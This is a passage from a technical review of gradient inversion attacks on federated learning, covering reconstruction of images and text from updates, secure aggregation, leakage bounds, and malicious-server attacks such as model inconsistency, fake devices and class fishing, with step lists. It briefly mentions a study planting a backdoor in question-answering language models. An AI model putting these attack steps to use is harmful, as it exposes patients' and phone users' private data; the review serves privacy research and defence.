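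The counting argument cannot explain this resistance, because ViT-B/16 has about 86 million parameters, several hundred times the number of values in one photograph. To look for another cause, Valadi and colleagues moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image. At intervals they checked whether a small step towards the image improved the gradient match more than the best of ten random steps of the same length. For the three detectors in normal training, the best random step improved the match more between 88% and 97% of the time, so a search starting from noise has no reliable direction to follow.

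Small-image versions of ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T behaved differently. The step towards the true image nearly always did better than the alternatives, yet the attack still failed unless it started close to that image. This is consistent with many images matching the gradient about equally well. An attacker may therefore face the ambiguity that Du and colleagues describe even when there are far fewer unknowns than parameters.

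These results are strong evidence about ordinary gradient matching, though from a small sample. Valadi and colleagues used one image per setting, and they chose the ImageNet picture by testing it on Swin-T, which may have made the other models look more resistant than they are. Attackers with learned priors can also do better. Valadi and colleagues cite an earlier attack, GradViT, that reconstructed 224-by-224-pixel photographs from a vision transformer's gradients using a second, pretrained network.

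Badiya and colleagues found a more recent exception in low-rank adaptation, in which participants train only a small set of added parameters and leave the rest of a pretrained model fixed. This shrinks $p$, which should make the participant's data harder to recover. But in their attack, the server specified extra trainable parameters that encode each image patch's position, and the attacker had a generative model. For single CIFAR-10 images, the extra parameters raised the average PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 dB.

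Badiya and colleagues describe this server as honest-but-curious because it announces the architecture and then follows the protocol. A server that added the parameters in order to extract data would be malicious. In either case, mixing still helped the participant. With 16 images and two to eight local steps, the same attack reached only 13 to 14 dB.

### Why text is different

Results on language models are much less reassuring. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, attacked GPT-2, a small language model, after it had trained for several epochs on short film reviews. They measured recovery with ROUGE-1, which scores the word overlap between the reconstruction and the original from 0 to 100. The score was 99.1 after two local epochs and still 95.7 after twenty. ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of neighbouring words and therefore also reflects word order, was 94.4 after twenty epochs.

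Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can test every token and keep the ones that fit the gradient. An attacker recovering an image instead has to adjust its guess gradually, because a pixel can take any value within a range, and may settle on the wrong image.

The test uses the same property of gradients that allows exact recovery from a fully connected layer. A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding, and its first layer multiplies these embeddings by a weight matrix $W$. If the rows of $Z$ are the embeddings of the tokens in the batch, and $G$ contains the corresponding errors, then

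$$\nabla_W \ell = Z^\top G$$

Every column of this gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. If the batch contains only tokens with embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the third entry of every column is zero, so the attacker can rule out a token with embedding (0, 0, 1).

In the smallest version of GPT-2, each embedding has 768 numbers, so this filter can fail once a batch contains about 768 different embeddings. Their weighted sums can then fill the whole space, and every token in the vocabulary appears to fit. Twenty sentences of 20 tokens total 400 tokens, which is below the limit, while sixteen reviews of 300 tokens total 4,800, which is well above it.

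Li and Li use the filter only as a first step, so that their attack can continue when it becomes unreliable:

1. They score every token on how well it fits the gradient of each attention head (one of several parallel parts of a transformer layer), and keep the best few thousand at most.
2. They assemble these tokens into candidate sentences, preferring ones that fit the second layer's gradient and read fluently.
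3. They compute the gradient of each candidate, and pick a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one.

With eight texts in a batch, the attack scored 98.7 on single sentences and 88.4 on long film reviews with a larger model, GPT-J. The best earlier attack scored 69.3 on the same reviews. The newer attack still recovered meaningful text from batches of up to 128 reviews, but at lower quality.

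The same equation suggests why extra local epochs do little to protect text. Each local step changes the errors $G$ but not the tokens. As long as the embeddings hardly move during local training, the total over all the steps is still a weighted sum of those embeddings, so the filter still works. Li and Li's results fit this explanation. With ten local epochs, a learning rate ten times smaller, which moves the model less, raised the ROUGE-1 score from about 95 to 99.8.

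It is less clear how far the multi-epoch result extends to phones. Li and Li do not state how many reviews each participant held in that experiment, so the scores cannot show how recovery declines as the dataset grows. Their datasets are also for classifying whole texts, whereas phone keyboard models are trained to predict the next word. Du and colleagues expect next-word models to pose different problems for an attacker because each word contributes its own term to the gradient.

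### The simulated X-ray federation

*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known medical experiment, which predates most of this work. The experiment simulated a group of hospitals training a classifier to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Eight sites had between 8 and 512 images and used batches of four or eight. A ninth, called the high-risk client, had a single image. Each site trained on all its images once per round, and the network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

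Chest X-rays look much alike, which makes it difficult to judge whether an attack has learned anything about a particular patient. Hatamizadeh and colleagues started the attack from an average of X-rays in another public collection. They then measured how much closer the attack came to the real image, using structural similarity (SSIM), a score on which identical images get 1:

$$\mathrm{RDLV} = \frac{\mathrm{SSIM}(T, I) - \mathrm{SSIM}(T, P)}{\mathrm{SSIM}(T, P)}$$

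Here $T$ is the training image, $I$ the reconstruction and $P$ the average X-ray. For the ninth site the average X-ray had an SSIM of 0.37, so a reconstruction with an SSIM of 0.5 would have a relative data leakage value (RDLV) of about 0.35. A positive RDLV does not mean that the patient is recognisable, since Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that even an image with an SSIM of about 0.5 can be unrecognisable.

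Only the ninth site had a positive value, and the attacker could also pick out its X-ray from the pool of all sites' images. Attacks on the other eight sites sometimes produced convincing X-rays, especially late in training, but these did not match any real patient. Hatamizadeh and colleagues concluded that sites with realistic amounts of data were not at high risk.

In later work, Du and colleagues recovered images from batches of 5 to 20, and Xia and colleagues from datasets of 50, so an update containing more than one image can still be vulnerable. Both studies, however, used much smaller images and untrained networks. The 2022 attack also used the running averages of batch-normalization statistics that each site sent back. Valadi and colleagues got better reconstructions from a ResNet-18 with the exact batch statistics, which a server can calculate after a single local step.

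By contrast, Valadi and colleagues found modern classifiers that resist image recovery even when the batch holds one image. They also observe that the X-ray attack relied heavily on knowing what a chest X-ray looks like, which would not help with photographs of arbitrary subjects. An attacker on a hospital consortium would normally have that knowledge, so this limitation matters less in medicine.

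The studies also disagree about when a model is most vulnerable. Du and colleagues found the early rounds riskiest, while Hatamizadeh and colleagues obtained better images in later ones. The results probably differ because Hatamizadeh and colleagues' X-ray model was pretrained on photographs and their attacker had batch-normalization statistics. When they trained a model from scratch instead, its updates were less likely to give recognisable images.

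### Phones compared with hospitals

If the server sees individual updates, a phone is usually an easier target than a hospital. A phone may train on a few dozen examples of what one person has typed or photographed, while a hospital may train on thousands of scans. A phone with 20 colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels has about 3 million unknown values, far fewer than the 11.7 million entries in a ResNet-18 gradient. A hospital with 4,800 greyscale scans of the same size has about 240 million unknown values, and with batches of 32, one epoch takes 150 steps, each on new images. Du and colleagues argue that attacks are impractical partly because participants typically hold thousands or tens of thousands of examples, which is true of many hospitals but probably not of most phones.

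Recovery depends on the number of examples used to compute an update, which can be much smaller than the number a hospital owns. Hospitals are nearly always online and can communicate often. If a consortium runs FedSGD with batches of 16, each update is computed from 16 scans even if the hospital has 50,000. A large archive helps protect against recovery only if the hospital trains on much of it before sending an update.

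Small hospitals are more like phones because they have little data. A clinic with 12 scans cannot mix them with thousands of others, and training for more epochs would only repeat the same 12, which did little to stop the attack by Xia and colleagues. Valadi and colleagues warn that medical projects commonly use small convolutional networks, low resolutions and designs that normalize before each convolution, all of which resemble the configurations they found vulnerable. There is little evidence against this concern. A site with eight images did not leak in the X-ray simulation, but the simulation tested only one network and an older attack.

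Sites that treat rare diseases are likely to be small, and their patients may be easier to identify, so a rough reconstruction could do more harm. But generative attacks may work less well on these sites. Du and colleagues found that such attacks did badly on images unlike those the generator had learned from, and public collections contain few scans of rare conditions. The scarcity of public scans would not help against an attacker who has obtained similar scans, or one who uses ordinary gradient matching on small images.

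Even a medium-sized hospital's tabular patient records can have fewer unknown values than the gradient has entries, so their number gives little protection. With 30 measurements per patient, 1,000 patients have only 30,000 unknown values, while a modest network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons has about 74,000 parameters, each with its own gradient entry. Such networks also start with a fully connected layer, which the attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi requires to recover whole batches exactly. Several local steps would disrupt that calculation. The resistance of modern image models is little evidence about models trained on tabular data, such as the one a Swedish pilot used to predict hospital readmissions.

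Some people's phones hold thousands of photographs or years of messages, and an update that covers all of them is about as hard to invert as a hospital's. For text, the number of tokens also matters. A set of 5,000 messages with 15 tokens each contains 75,000 tokens, far more than the embedding size of any model that fits on a phone. But a phone trains only while it is idle and charging, and if the operator limits each session to a few hundred examples to save time and battery, the update again covers only a small part of the phone's data.

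## How the number of participants hides one update

A large batch hides each example among the others that the same participant holds. Secure aggregation extends this across participants, because the server learns only the sum of their updates. Under FedSGD, the weighted sum is exactly the gradient of one batch containing all their examples. To an honest-but-curious server, five hospitals with batches of 16 photographs therefore look like one hospital with a batch of 80. For a ResNet-18 and colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the unknown values outnumber the gradient's entries once the batch reaches 78, so the five hospitals are just above that threshold. By comparison, a thousand phones with 20 photographs each amount to a batch of 20,000.

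By this calculation, phones are much better protected than hospitals. But the calculation assumes that the other members of the cohort are real, that they keep their updates private, and that the server sent everyone the same model.

### How the masks cancel

The protocol in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) builds on a simple masking scheme. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Sums wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so the size of a masked number reveals nothing about the update.

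Suppose that hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 12 and 20, and that numbers wrap around at 100. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 73, and B and C on 18. In each pair, the hospital that comes first in the alphabet adds the number:

| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 40 + 73 | 118, which wraps to 18 |
| B | 12 | − 40 + 18 | −10, which wraps to 90 |
| C | 20 | − 73 − 18 | −71, which wraps to 29 |

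The server adds 18, 90 and 29 to get 137, which wraps to 37, the sum of the three updates. From the 18 alone it cannot tell whether A's update was 5 or 95, because every mask was equally likely. Real updates have millions of entries. Participants convert each entry to a whole number and mask it separately. Each pair can agree on a short secret and expand it into the same long sequence of random numbers, so they do not need to exchange millions of them.

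Phones often disconnect halfway through. If C disconnects before sending its update, the server gets 18 + 90 = 108, which wraps to 8 instead of 17, the true sum of A and B, because their masks with C have not cancelled. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each participant split its secrets into shares and distribute them among the others. If enough participants remain, the server can use their shares to rebuild C's masks (73 + 18 = 91) and subtract them, which gives 8 − 91 = −83, or 17 after wrapping.

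This repair exposes C's update if C was only slow. When its 29 arrives, the server can remove the same masks and read the update: 29 + 91 = 120, which wraps to 20. Each participant therefore also adds a private mask, which it shares with nobody in advance. The others will help the server remove either C's pairwise masks or C's private mask, but never both. The protocol works even if a third of the participants drop out. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the published version also stays secure against an attacker who sees everything on the server and controls up to a third of the devices.

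Institutions rarely drop out, so some designers omit these precautions. In *ACCESS-FL* (Nazemi, Mandalari and colleagues, 2024), a protocol for stable networks such as banks and hospitals, each participant shares masks with only two others and has no private mask. This saves a lot of computation if the server is honest-but-curious. But if both partners gave the server the secrets they share with a participant, it could unmask that participant's update, no matter how large the cohort.

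### What the sum still shows

Summing participants' updates obscures each contribution and hides who made it. Bonawitz and colleagues note that if a model has a separate parameter for every word, the server still learns that somebody typed a certain word in this round, but not who.

Hiding the source of an update gives more protection when there are more participants. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes a federation of pharmaceutical companies in which only the companies, and not the server, learn the combined model. A member can still use a membership attack to find out that somebody trained on a particular sample, but it cannot tell which company did, as long as all of them take part in every round. In a federation of ten, that leaves nine other companies as possible sources, but in a federation of two, the attacker knows it was the other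 company. The federation relied on legal controls as well as cryptography to make the remaining risk acceptable.

*When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes an attack on the training of question-answering language models. The attacker could learn about the general distribution of the participants' data from the sums alone, and then plant a backdoor in the model. This is less than recovering a named person's record, but the paper warns that with few participants the sum may still contain enough information for reconstruction.

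*Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) looks at the final result instead. Several institutions jointly extract common patterns from donors' immune cells, and secure aggregation hides each institution's contribution. The published patterns can still reveal that someone was a donor, because they tend to fit the donors used to find them better than they fit anyone else. An attacker who already has a person's data can test for this by measuring how closely the patterns reproduce it.

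### Subtracting one's own update

Secure aggregation gives two hospitals almost no protection from each other. Each can calculate the average update from two consecutive models. If hospital A sent 0.3 for some parameter and the average is 0.5, then hospital B must have sent 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7. When the hospitals have different amounts of data, A also needs to know how many examples B used, which partners often know or can guess.

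Hospital A now has hospital B's exact update and can try any attack on it that a server could try without secure aggregation. Stronger encryption would not help, because A used only its own update and a model it was entitled to receive. The server sees only the sum, so it learns less than either hospital.

In a group of more than two, members have to work together to isolate another member's update. If three of five hospitals pool their updates, they can subtract them from the total to get the sum of the other two, and if four do so, they get the fifth hospital's update. A phone that subtracts its own update from the total for a cohort of 1,000 is left with the sum of the other 999.

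The server can also isolate one update by subtraction if it can obtain several sums in the same round. *FedAttr* (2026) assumes that the server can request the sum over any subset of participants above a minimum size, and uses these sums to decide whether one participant's data contains watermarked documents. In the example above, the sum for all three hospitals is 37 and the sum for A and B is 17, so C's update must be 20. A minimum size protects participants only if the protocol also restricts which overlapping groups the server can request sums for.

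### A bound on the leakage

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, calculated how much a sum can reveal about one of its parts. They used mutual information, which measures in bits how much learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. Suppose $N$ participants each compute a FedSGD gradient on a batch of $B$ examples. In one round, the sum reveals at most this much about any one participant's update:

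$$I \le \frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2}\ln\frac{N}{N-1}$$

Here $C$ is a constant that depends on how the gradients are distributed, and $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which a gradient varies. The value of $d^*$ can be much smaller than the number of parameters.

The second term is what the leakage would be if gradients followed a normal distribution. The sum of $N$ such updates has $N$ times the variance of one. Once an attacker knows one participant's update, the remaining uncertainty about the sum comes from the other $N-1$ and is lower by $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{N}{N-1}$ for each direction. The first term corrects for gradients that are not quite normal, and it shrinks as $N$ and $B$ grow because sums of many independent quantities approach a normal distribution.

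| Cohort size $N$ | $\ln\frac{N}{N-1}$ | Second term, if $d^*$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 5,000 bits |
| 5 | 0.22 | 1,610 bits |
| 20 | 0.051 | 370 bits |
| 6,500 | 0.00015 | 1.1 bits |

Elkordy and colleagues estimate that one CIFAR-10 image contains about 1,400 bits, so the ceiling for two hospitals is more than three images' worth per round, while for 6,500 phones it is close to zero. Batch size appears only in the first term, so even very large batches cannot make up for having only two hospitals.

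The proof needs several assumptions:

- All participants draw their data from the same distribution.
- After correlations have been removed, the entries of a gradient are independent, as they would be if gradients were normally distributed. (A different condition on the shape of the distribution also works.)
- Nobody drops out or colludes. If some do, $N$ becomes the number of honest participants who remain, so five hospitals of which three collude have the ceiling of a cohort of two.

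Elkordy and colleagues justify the independence assumption with theoretical models of training that require a smooth loss function. They acknowledge that this requirement excludes networks with ReLUs, which include most of the image classifiers that attackers have studied.

### Measured leakage

Elkordy and colleagues also estimated the leakage directly, by training a small neural network to measure the mutual information. They divided the CIFAR-10 images and the MNIST handwritten digits evenly among 50 simulated participants, and varied the number taking part in each round from 2 to 50. With about 20 participants and batches of 32, a round of FedSGD leaked less than 5% of the information in a CIFAR-10 batch and less than 2% for MNIST.

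These percentages are less reassuring than they sound. Five per cent of 32 images is 1.6 images' worth of information, and the estimate cannot show whether it is spread thinly over the whole batch or concentrated in a few pictures. When the batch grew from 16 to 256 images, the leakage for CIFAR-10 fell from about 12% to less than 1%. But 12% of 16 images is about 1.9 images' worth, and 1% of 256 is about 2.6, so the total may hardly have changed, although each image's share of it became much smaller.

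The same applies to FedAvg, where leakage fell below 0.1% of a participant's whole dataset. For CIFAR-10, that dataset was 1,000 images, so up to one image's worth could still leak. Extra epochs on the same data increased the leakage, but less than proportionally.

To test their estimates in practice, Elkordy and colleagues ran Zhu and colleagues' gradient matching on the summed gradients. As the number of participants grew, reconstruction quality fell at almost the same rate as the estimated leakage. This is good evidence for the trend, but it comes from a one-layer network on handwritten digits.

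Hospitals rarely draw their data from the same distribution, because they have different scanners and patients, and some specialise. Elkordy and colleagues tested the effect of such differences by giving participants unequal mixtures of CIFAR-10 classes, and by using characters from 3,500 writers, each treated as a participant. Leakage still fell as the number of participants grew, so the trend probably doesn't depend on identically distributed data. However, these participants all drew from the same small set of objects or characters. A hospital that is the only one to treat a disease has no participants with similar data to help hide its update.

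### When a sum exposes one participant

Elkordy and colleagues give an example in which adding updates together hides nothing. Simplified to four entries, it looks like this:

| Participant | Update |
|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 3, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 4, 2, 0) |
| 3 | (3, 2, 1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 2, 2, 5) |
| Sum | (7, 9, 8, 5) |

Only participant 4 contributes to the last entry, so the server learns that value exactly. If changing one record would turn the 5 into a 6, the server can tell from the sum which version of the record participant 4 had. The sum therefore doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite $\varepsilon$.

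In practice, a phone whose owner types an unusual surname may be the only one in the cohort with a non-zero gradient for that word. If a model of patient records has a separate input for each diagnosis code, the weights for a rare code change only if some hospital has a patient with it. The other members of a consortium may well know which hospital that is.

Elkordy and colleagues argue that such patterns are very unlikely in training. Their bound does not rule them out because mutual information is an average weighted by probability, so a rare but complete exposure barely affects it. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (Zhang, Psounis and Avestimehr, 2024), by three of the same researchers, showed that a sum can offer a worst-case guarantee without added noise only if every update a participant might send lies within the range of variation of the others' combined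 updates. If that combined variation is normally distributed and covers every direction, the sum is differentially private, and $\varepsilon$ depends on the direction in which the combined updates vary least.

Zhang and colleagues found that large neural networks almost never meet this condition. The variation comes from which examples each participant happens to pick for its batch, so a participant's update can vary in no more directions than the participant has examples. Twenty hospitals with 1,000 scans each cover at most 20,000 directions, and 6,500 phones with 100 examples each cover at most 650,000, while the gradient of a ResNet-18 has 11.7 million entries. Participants that train on all their data in every round contribute no variation of this kind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some noise must still be added.

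The amount of noise that seems necessary depends on whether one considers average or worst-case leakage. In a test on MNIST, strengthening the noise from $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ to $\varepsilon = 5$ reduced average leakage from 0.234% to 0.056% with two participants, but only from 0.046% to 0.034% with 1,000. With 1,000 participants, the model stayed more than 90% accurate under the weak noise, whereas even $\varepsilon = 10$ made it unusable. Elkordy and colleagues, who ran the test, therefore argued for large cohorts with very little noise. However, the worst-case guarantee at $\varepsilon = 5{,}000$ is meaningless, so this combination would not protect the owner of the unusual surname.

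### Sending different models to different participants

All of this assumes that the server follows the protocol. Shi and colleagues conclude that aggregation and larger batches generally defeat honest-but-curious attackers, but that malicious ones often get around secure aggregation. One way is to influence what the participants put into the sum. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, describe an attack that works as follows:

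1. The server picks a target and sends it the real model.
2. It sends everyone else a copy whose ReLUs always receive zero or a negative number, for example because the server has set the weights before them to zero.
3. These ReLUs pass back no gradient, so the other participants train as instructed but obtain updates of zero.
4. Secure aggregation correctly adds the zeros to the target's gradient, and the server receives the target's gradient on its own.

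In the example with three hospitals, A and B would send masked zeros and the sum would be 20, which is C's update. The server would get this update without breaking the cryptography, leaving C as exposed as it would be without secure aggregation. The attack takes one round per target, works for a cohort of any size, and requires no prior knowledge of the data. It also works with FedAvg, where everyone but the target returns the model unchanged and the server subtracts those known copies from the total.

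The other participants could notice that their gradients are entirely zero and refuse to continue, leaving the server with too few participants to unmask the sum. Pasquini and colleagues therefore designed a version that is harder to detect. The server trains the target's model so that two chosen parameters have a non-zero gradient only if a particular image is in the batch, and it makes the gradients of only those two parameters zero for everyone else. In tests on a ResNet-20, the method never missed the image when it was present. Its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128, with a few false alarms from similar pictures. Zeros are common in gradients during normal training, so two more in a model with hundreds of thousands of parameters would not stand out.

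Participants can block both versions by checking that they all received the same model. They could exchange digitally signed fingerprints of it, although this takes an extra round of messages. Pasquini and colleagues also suggest deriving the masks from the model itself. Suppose A and C compute their shared mask from their secret and the model each received. If the models differ, A might add 73 while C subtracts 31, and the server gets a meaningless total. Both checks require participants to know each other's public keys in advance. The 2025 survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* still lists consistency checks among its recommendations.

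Even if all clients must receive the same model, a server can still send them all an altered one. *ARES* describes an attack that changes only the weights and biases, so that each neuron in a fully connected layer responds to as few examples as possible. The attacker can then divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover inputs, and the attack reportedly remains effective under secure aggregation.

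Cohort size also matters because the sum contains every participant's examples. Earlier attacks that sort examples this way work best with about four times as many neurons as examples. Five hospitals with 32 scans each would require 640 neurons, an ordinary layer size, while 1,000 phones with 20 photographs each would require 80,000. ARES loosens this requirement by using a later layer to separate examples that are still mixed, so the neuron count makes an attack on the phones harder but does not rule it out.

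### Filling the cohort with fake devices

A malicious server can also select one real phone and fill the rest of the cohort with fake devices that it controls. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes this attack. The fake devices send zeros, or any other values the server knows, so the server can work out the real phone's update from the sum.

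Distributed differential privacy was meant to guard against a server that sees the sum, but it relies on everyone adding some noise. If the total noise should have a standard deviation of $\sigma c$, where $c$ is the clipping bound, each of the $M$ participants adds noise with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2 c^2}{M-1}$$

With $\sigma = 0.1$, $c = 1$ and $M = 100$, the sum should contain noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1, but a single phone adds only 0.01. The fake participants add none, so the target's update is protected by a tenth of the intended noise. In a supposed cohort of 1,000, the phone would add only about 0.003. A larger cohort makes the sum safer when the other participants are honest, but it leaves an isolated phone with less protection.

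Boenisch and colleagues also altered the model so that the same image could be extracted from many neurons, up to 70 times in one test. Averaging these copies removes much of the remaining noise. To find out how many fakes the server needs, they simulated cohorts of 50 participants with 20 CIFAR-10 images each and varied the number of real ones:

| Real participants out of 50, including the target | Share of the target's images the server could isolate |
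|---|---|
| 1 | 87% |
| 5 | 63% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 40 | 0% |

The protection returns gradually as the server adds real participants. A server that controls half the cohort can still isolate some of the target's images, at least in the fully connected network used here. The proofs for secure aggregation assume the attacker controls only a limited share of the devices, so they do not cover this case.

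A server that sends different models to different participants needs no fake devices and no control over who is selected. But because the other participants are real, they still add their share of the noise, so the target's update remains hidden if the total noise is large enough. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the target is still worse off than in an honest sum, because anything the server learns must have come from the target.

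### Anonymous phones and named institutions

Fake devices are a realistic threat on phones. Boenisch and colleagues cite a research project in which Google researchers added 189 devices they controlled to the live training of the company's keyboard. That many devices would fill a small cohort but only a fraction of one with thousands of members. A server operator can create more, though doing so takes resources, and a phone cannot verify that the other devices in its cohort belong to real users. Boenisch and colleagues add that a few colluding employees might be able to approve the necessary changes and run the attack for only a few rounds.

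Phones can do little to prevent this because they have no independent way to identify one another. Bonawitz and colleagues acknowledged that phones must exchange their keys through the server, which could impersonate other phones during the exchange. They considered this risk tolerable because the code for the exchange is short enough to audit and could run on hardware that proves which program it is executing. Pasquini and colleagues instead assume that a trusted authority vouches for every device's key, which rules out the simplest fakes. But if the company that runs the server also issues the keys, it can vouch for its own devices.

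Faking a participant is much harder in cross-silo learning, where the participants are institutions such as hospitals. The members of a consortium know each other and can exchange keys in person, and usually all of them take part in every round, so the server has no cohort to choose. The closest equivalent to a fake device is a real member that colludes. In a consortium of three, two colluding members are enough to expose the third, whereas the server in Boenisch and colleagues' simulation had to supply 49 fake devices to isolate one phone completely. Contracts and reputations discourage collusion, but they are less reassuring when the members are competing drug companies.

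The attack in which the server sends out different models doesn't need fake or colluding participants, and it could target each of five hospitals in turn over five rounds. But hospitals are also better placed to stop it, because five institutions can easily compare fingerprints of the model after each download. A phone has to rely on software that the server's operator normally writes.

In a small consortium, the more likely problem is still that a member subtracts its own update from the total, because nobody has to break a rule or alter any code to do so. A curious employee at one of two hospitals could do it with files already on the hospital's computers, and the other hospital could not detect it.

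## What happens when examples share a label

Secure aggregation turns a cohort into one large batch, but how well that batch hides an example also depends on the labels in it. In a classification model, each class has its own neuron in the last layer, and an example usually contributes far more to the gradient for its own class's neuron than to the others. If no other example in the batch has the same label, that neuron's gradient comes mostly from the one example, whereas examples that share a label have their contributions mixed together. A malicious server can often overcome this mixing, even when many examples share the label.

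### Why a unique label exposes an example

Label reading relied on the errors at a class's neuron, which are $p - 1$ for an example of that class and $p$ for any other. Suppose an untrained model gives each of 1,000 classes a probability $p$ of 0.001, and a participant computes a gradient on 32 photographs, of which one shows a heron. At the heron neuron, that photograph has an error of −0.999 and the other 31 have errors of 0.001 each. If $f$ is the list of features that the last layer receives for the heron and $\bar f$ is the average for the other photographs, dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives

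$$\frac{-0.999\,f + 0.031\,\bar f}{-0.999 + 0.031} \approx 1.03\,f - 0.03\,\bar f$$

The server therefore gets the heron's features almost unmixed. If two photographs show herons, the same division gives about $0.51 f_1 + 0.51 f_2 - 0.02 \bar f$, which is close to the average of their features and doesn't match either photograph's own.

This separation depends on having many classes. If a model has two classes and gives each a probability of 0.5, every example has an error of 0.5 or −0.5 at both neurons. Each example then has equal weight in the gradient, so even if only one scan shows a tumour, the gradient mixes it with the others.

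Shared labels also make gradient matching harder. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the label-reading methods of the time could not tell how many images shared a label, or which ones. When the attacker had to search for the labels and the images together, the reconstructions of 16 CIFAR-10 images got worse. Chen and Vikalo's later method recovers how many images have each label, but not which images they are.

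Shared labels hinder an attacker much less when the attack reads the first layer instead of the last, as Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's does. The malicious-server version of their attack recovered whole batches of up to 512 records from phone motion sensors. The records cover only six activities, so a batch of 512 averages about 85 records per label.

### How often labels collide

If $B$ examples are spread evenly and independently over $K$ classes, the chance that a given example has its class to itself is

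$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right)^{B-1}$$

and the chance that all $B$ labels differ is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{B-1}\left(1 - \frac{i}{K}\right)$$

With 1,000 classes and 32 images, a given image is alone in its class about 97% of the time, but all 32 labels differ only about 61% of the time, because any of the 496 pairs of images can share a label. The first figure matters more to an attacker, since two images sharing a label leave the other 30 as exposed as before.

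The chance that a given example is alone in its class falls quickly as the batch grows or the number of classes shrinks:

| Number of classes | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 48% | 4% | 0% |
| 100 | 93% | 73% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 97% | 77% |

If a phone has 10 examples and there are 1,000 possible labels, all 10 examples have different labels about 96% of the time. If 6,500 such phones take part in a round, however, their summed update covers 65,000 examples, or about 65 per label. Examples from phones therefore share labels mainly because the updates are summed, and this protection disappears if the server can see individual updates.

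A hospital's examples often share a label because hospitals have few classes and large datasets. With two diagnoses, any batch of three or more examples must include two with the same label. A hospital that sorts 4,800 scans into 100 diagnoses has an average of 48 per class, even before its update is combined with those of other hospitals. But a hospital that runs FedSGD with batches of 16 and a long list of diagnoses is in much the same position as a single phone, because few examples in a batch are likely to share a label.

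### Uneven labels

Labels in real datasets are usually spread unevenly, and the rare ones are often the most sensitive. Suppose a disease appears in 1% of a hospital's scans. A batch of 32 contains exactly one such scan about 23% of the time and more than one about 4% of the time. The healthy patients in a batch share a label, but when the disease appears, only one patient has that label about 85% of the time.

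The same thing happens in a sum over many phones. In a keyboard model, the label is the next word, and in a sum of 65,000 examples, common words are each the label for thousands of them. A word that makes up one in a million examples has a 6% chance of appearing in the sum, but if it does, it appears only once about 97% of the time.

Skew can also produce collisions on a single phone. If someone's ten photographs all show the same dog and so share a label, an attacker who sees that phone's update gets a mixture of the ten. This protects the person less than a mixture of strangers' photographs would, because whatever the attacker learns still concerns one person. If nobody else in the cohort has photographs with that label, the attacker can also get the same mixture from the sum of the cohort's updates.

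### Class fishing

A malicious server doesn't have to wait for a convenient batch. Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification*, showed how to make one class dominate an update by changing only the last layer, which gives each class its score. The attack, which they call class fishing, works as follows:

1. The server picks a target class and leaves the weights for that class alone.
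2. It sets the weights for every other class to zero and their biases to a large number, which was 1,000 in the experiments.
3. It sends the model out, and the participants compute their gradients as usual.

The altered model gives the target class almost no probability, whatever the image. Suppose the target's score is 2 and the other 999 classes each have a score of 12. The target's probability is then

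$$p = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + 999\,e^{12}} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-8}$$

An image from the target class has an error of $p - 1$, or almost exactly −1, at the target neuron. An image from any other class has an error of only $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ there. Its errors at the other neurons are larger, but those neurons have weights of zero, so they pass nothing back to the earlier layers. The earlier layers' gradients therefore come almost entirely from the target class. Even 65,000 images from other classes would together produce only about 0.3% as much error at the target neuron as one target image.

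If the batch contains one target image, the server now has nearly that image's gradient and can use any attack that works on a single example. Wen and colleagues combined class fishing with an earlier attack that calculates an image directly from a vision transformer's gradients. On its own, the earlier attack gave a PSNR of 23.3 dB for a single image, 12.7 dB for a batch of two and 8.4 dB for a batch of 256. With class fishing, it gave 21.5 dB for a batch of 256. These figures are for the best-reconstructed image in each batch. The attack also needed a simplified transformer without some of its usual connections.

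Class fishing filters out images from other classes but does not separate images within the target class. Among 6,500 phones with 10 images each, it would leave a mixture of about 65 images. In a hospital with two equally common diagnoses, it would filter out only half of the scans.

### Feature fishing

To separate images that share a label, Wen and colleagues added what they call feature fishing. The server picks one of the features that the last layer receives, $f_k$, and a threshold $\theta$. It then sets the last layer so that the target class has the score

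$$z = \beta\,(f_k - \theta)$$

where $\beta$ is a large number, and every other class has a score of zero.

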